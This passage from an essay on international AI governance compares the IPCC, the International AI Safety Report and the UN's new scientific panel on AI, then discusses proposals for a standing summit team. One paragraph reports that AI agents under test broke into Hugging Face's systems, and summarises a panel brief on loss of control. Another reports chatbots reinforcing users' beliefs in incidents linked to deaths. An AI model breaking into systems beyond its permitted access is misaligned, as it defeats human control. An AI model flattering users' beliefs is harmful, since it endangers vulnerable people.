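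Both steps would be harder to carry out for AI. Climate scientists can base their probabilities on physical models and long records of measurements, but nobody has anything comparable for a loss of control over AI. Governments that signed a declaration in New Delhi without the word "risk" might also have trouble approving a summary that describes many risks. They could probably still remove sentences they disliked, because the scientists' veto would only help keep false ones out.

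Time is the greater obstacle. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and the UN biodiversity panel's takes three. An AI assessment that started at Bletchley in November 2023 and followed the IPCC's schedule would be ready in late 2029 at the earliest, whereas OpenAI's o3 results made parts of the first full Safety Report out of date before it was published. The IPCC's long cycle allows its thorough review, so a faster panel would have to review less thoroughly.

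Critics of the IPCC say that its search for consensus favours expected outcomes, for which scientists can agree on numbers, and plays down more extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel modelled closely on the IPCC might therefore say least about the dangers that led governments to commission a report at Bletchley.

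### The UN's panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has some of the IPCC's features but not those that slow the IPCC down most. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and allows it to add shorter thematic briefs. The panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI but not its military uses.

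Researchers tried to influence this mandate while governments were negotiating it. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a set of recommendations from Julia Morse and colleagues at Oxford, responds to a draft dated 19 March 2025. It came out about three months before the General Assembly adopted the final text.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. Ressa had signed the openness letter, and another member, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, had served on France's AI commission.

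| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau, from nominees | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Schedule | Six to seven years per cycle | A full edition before each recent summit | An annual report, with briefs in between |
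| Governments' power over the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through their nominees | No approval step in the mandate |

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, although four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

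The governments couldn't agree on detailed rules of procedure either, so they left the panel to write its own. They asked the UN to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged donors to contribute, which leaves its income uncertain.

The panel then had less than four months to produce its first report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, where the panel had to present it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) described the participants as governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. The panel therefore worked to the UN's calendar instead of the summits', and its report came out about as close to the meeting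 as the Safety Report's interim version had to the Seoul summit.

The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the economy and security to human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The panel also linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs. The Standard reported that most countries, even rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, which is a good argument for a panel that publishes for all of them.

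Ressa said the panel included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus for it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the resulting report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They would expect 40 experts from different fields to disagree, but the report notes only that no member endorses every point. They want it to present competing views and use calibrated language, as the IPCC does. They also object that it gives more attention to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which mirrors the research interests of the panel's best-known members. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

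Tucker and colleagues also worry about the panel's funding. The panel's report names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't publish the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but ask it to publish more so that readers can judge. They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter what the panel writes. The United Nations states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which partly answers the question, but a panel that depends on voluntary donations can come under pressure without formal review.

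In Bommasani's terms, the panel still mostly sums up evidence. Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and a rule that admits only what scientists broadly accept does not narrow their disagreements on other points. Bommasani wrote his paper before the panel existed, and said in a footnote that the panel's function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardised its role.

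Thematic briefs may turn out to be the most useful product of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), appeared on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In it, Bengio explained that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together outside a laboratory. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. At an event the same day, reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Bengio wanted a rational discussion that included the uncertainty.

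Also on 21 September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They can't have been responding to a brief published that day, though they had had time to react to the incident itself. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, noted a call for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had asked for something similar.

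### Two reports with one chair

Bengio now chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which have different stated scopes. The UN panel covers AI in general, including its benefits for health, education and farming, while the 2026 Safety Report covered only emerging risks, partly to complement the panel. This division looks more like Bengio's own arrangement than an agreement between institutions, since the General Assembly's resolution doesn't mention the Safety Report. Their work also overlaps, as the panel's first brief, on AI agents and loss of control, dealt with one of the Safety Report's central subjects.

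As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have announced a permanent home for the Safety Report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) discussed the idea in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, three months after the interim version came out. They thought the UK-led project had achieved a lot in a short time, but pointed to its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate.

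The UK has so far kept the International AI Safety Report going one edition at a time. A 2025 contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, shows that the UK hired Bengio's institute, Mila, to recruit experts for the 2025/2026 edition. The report's secretariat had not moved when that edition came out, according to PR Newswire.

Moving the Safety Report to the UN panel would give it a wider membership and a regular audience, but might not secure its future. The UN calls the panel a standing mechanism, but the resolution lets the General Assembly decide at a review planned for 2027 whether to continue it. The panel's 40 members would also have to divide their time between the Safety Report and their other subjects. Leaving the report with the UK would preserve its speed and focus but keep it dependent on one government's budget and goodwill.

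The UN panel may matter more for the next summit, in Geneva. It plans to present its first comprehensive report at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, three to seven weeks before the summit. Diplomats were discussing drafts of the Paris statement about four weeks before the Paris summit, so a report in early May might still reach the people drafting the Geneva text.

### A standing team for the summits

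Velasco and colleagues would rather make the summits themselves more permanent. They argue that no other forum is devoted to the most capable AI systems, and that a broader agenda would involve many more companies and pull the summits into disputes such as how to regulate social media. The first hosts also had expertise in AI safety that later hosts might lack.

Velasco and colleagues' most important proposal for continuity was a small core team that would stay in place from one summit to the next. It would preserve knowledge of what earlier hosts had done, while each host added its own staff. They preferred this to a fully independent secretariat inside an international organisation, to avoid a large bureaucracy. They also proposed that ministers and technical experts meet between the annual summits to check whether governments and companies had kept their promises. At such a meeting in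 late 2024, participants might have noticed that work on the thresholds promised at Seoul was not on track.

Countries with advanced AI industries, concentrated talent or relevant regulation would form a core group, keep a roadmap for several years and choose future hosts from among themselves. The leading AI companies would join them, perhaps as observers. A wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, on an agenda set by the host.

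This would probably produce more precise commitments, since fewer governments would have to agree. But it would leave most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration out of the discussions about the most dangerous systems, even though an attack or accident could affect them too. The UN panel has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to cooperate regularly with the UN, which would make the excluded countries a little less isolated but wouldn't give them a vote.

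Many of the memo's 30 authors had taken part in earlier attempts to influence the summits. Bengio and Xue Lan had signed the risk paper, and Yi Zeng had signed the Ditchley statement. Lucia Velasco and Scott Singer later contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, as Bengio and colleagues record, and eight of the memo's authors had also co-written, with Pouget, the 2024 paper on that report's future. They knew the summits' weaknesses from experience, but some would also be natural candidates to join a standing team or advise it as experts. Two others worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would gain a place in the core group. The memo states that its authors don't all agree with every recommendation.
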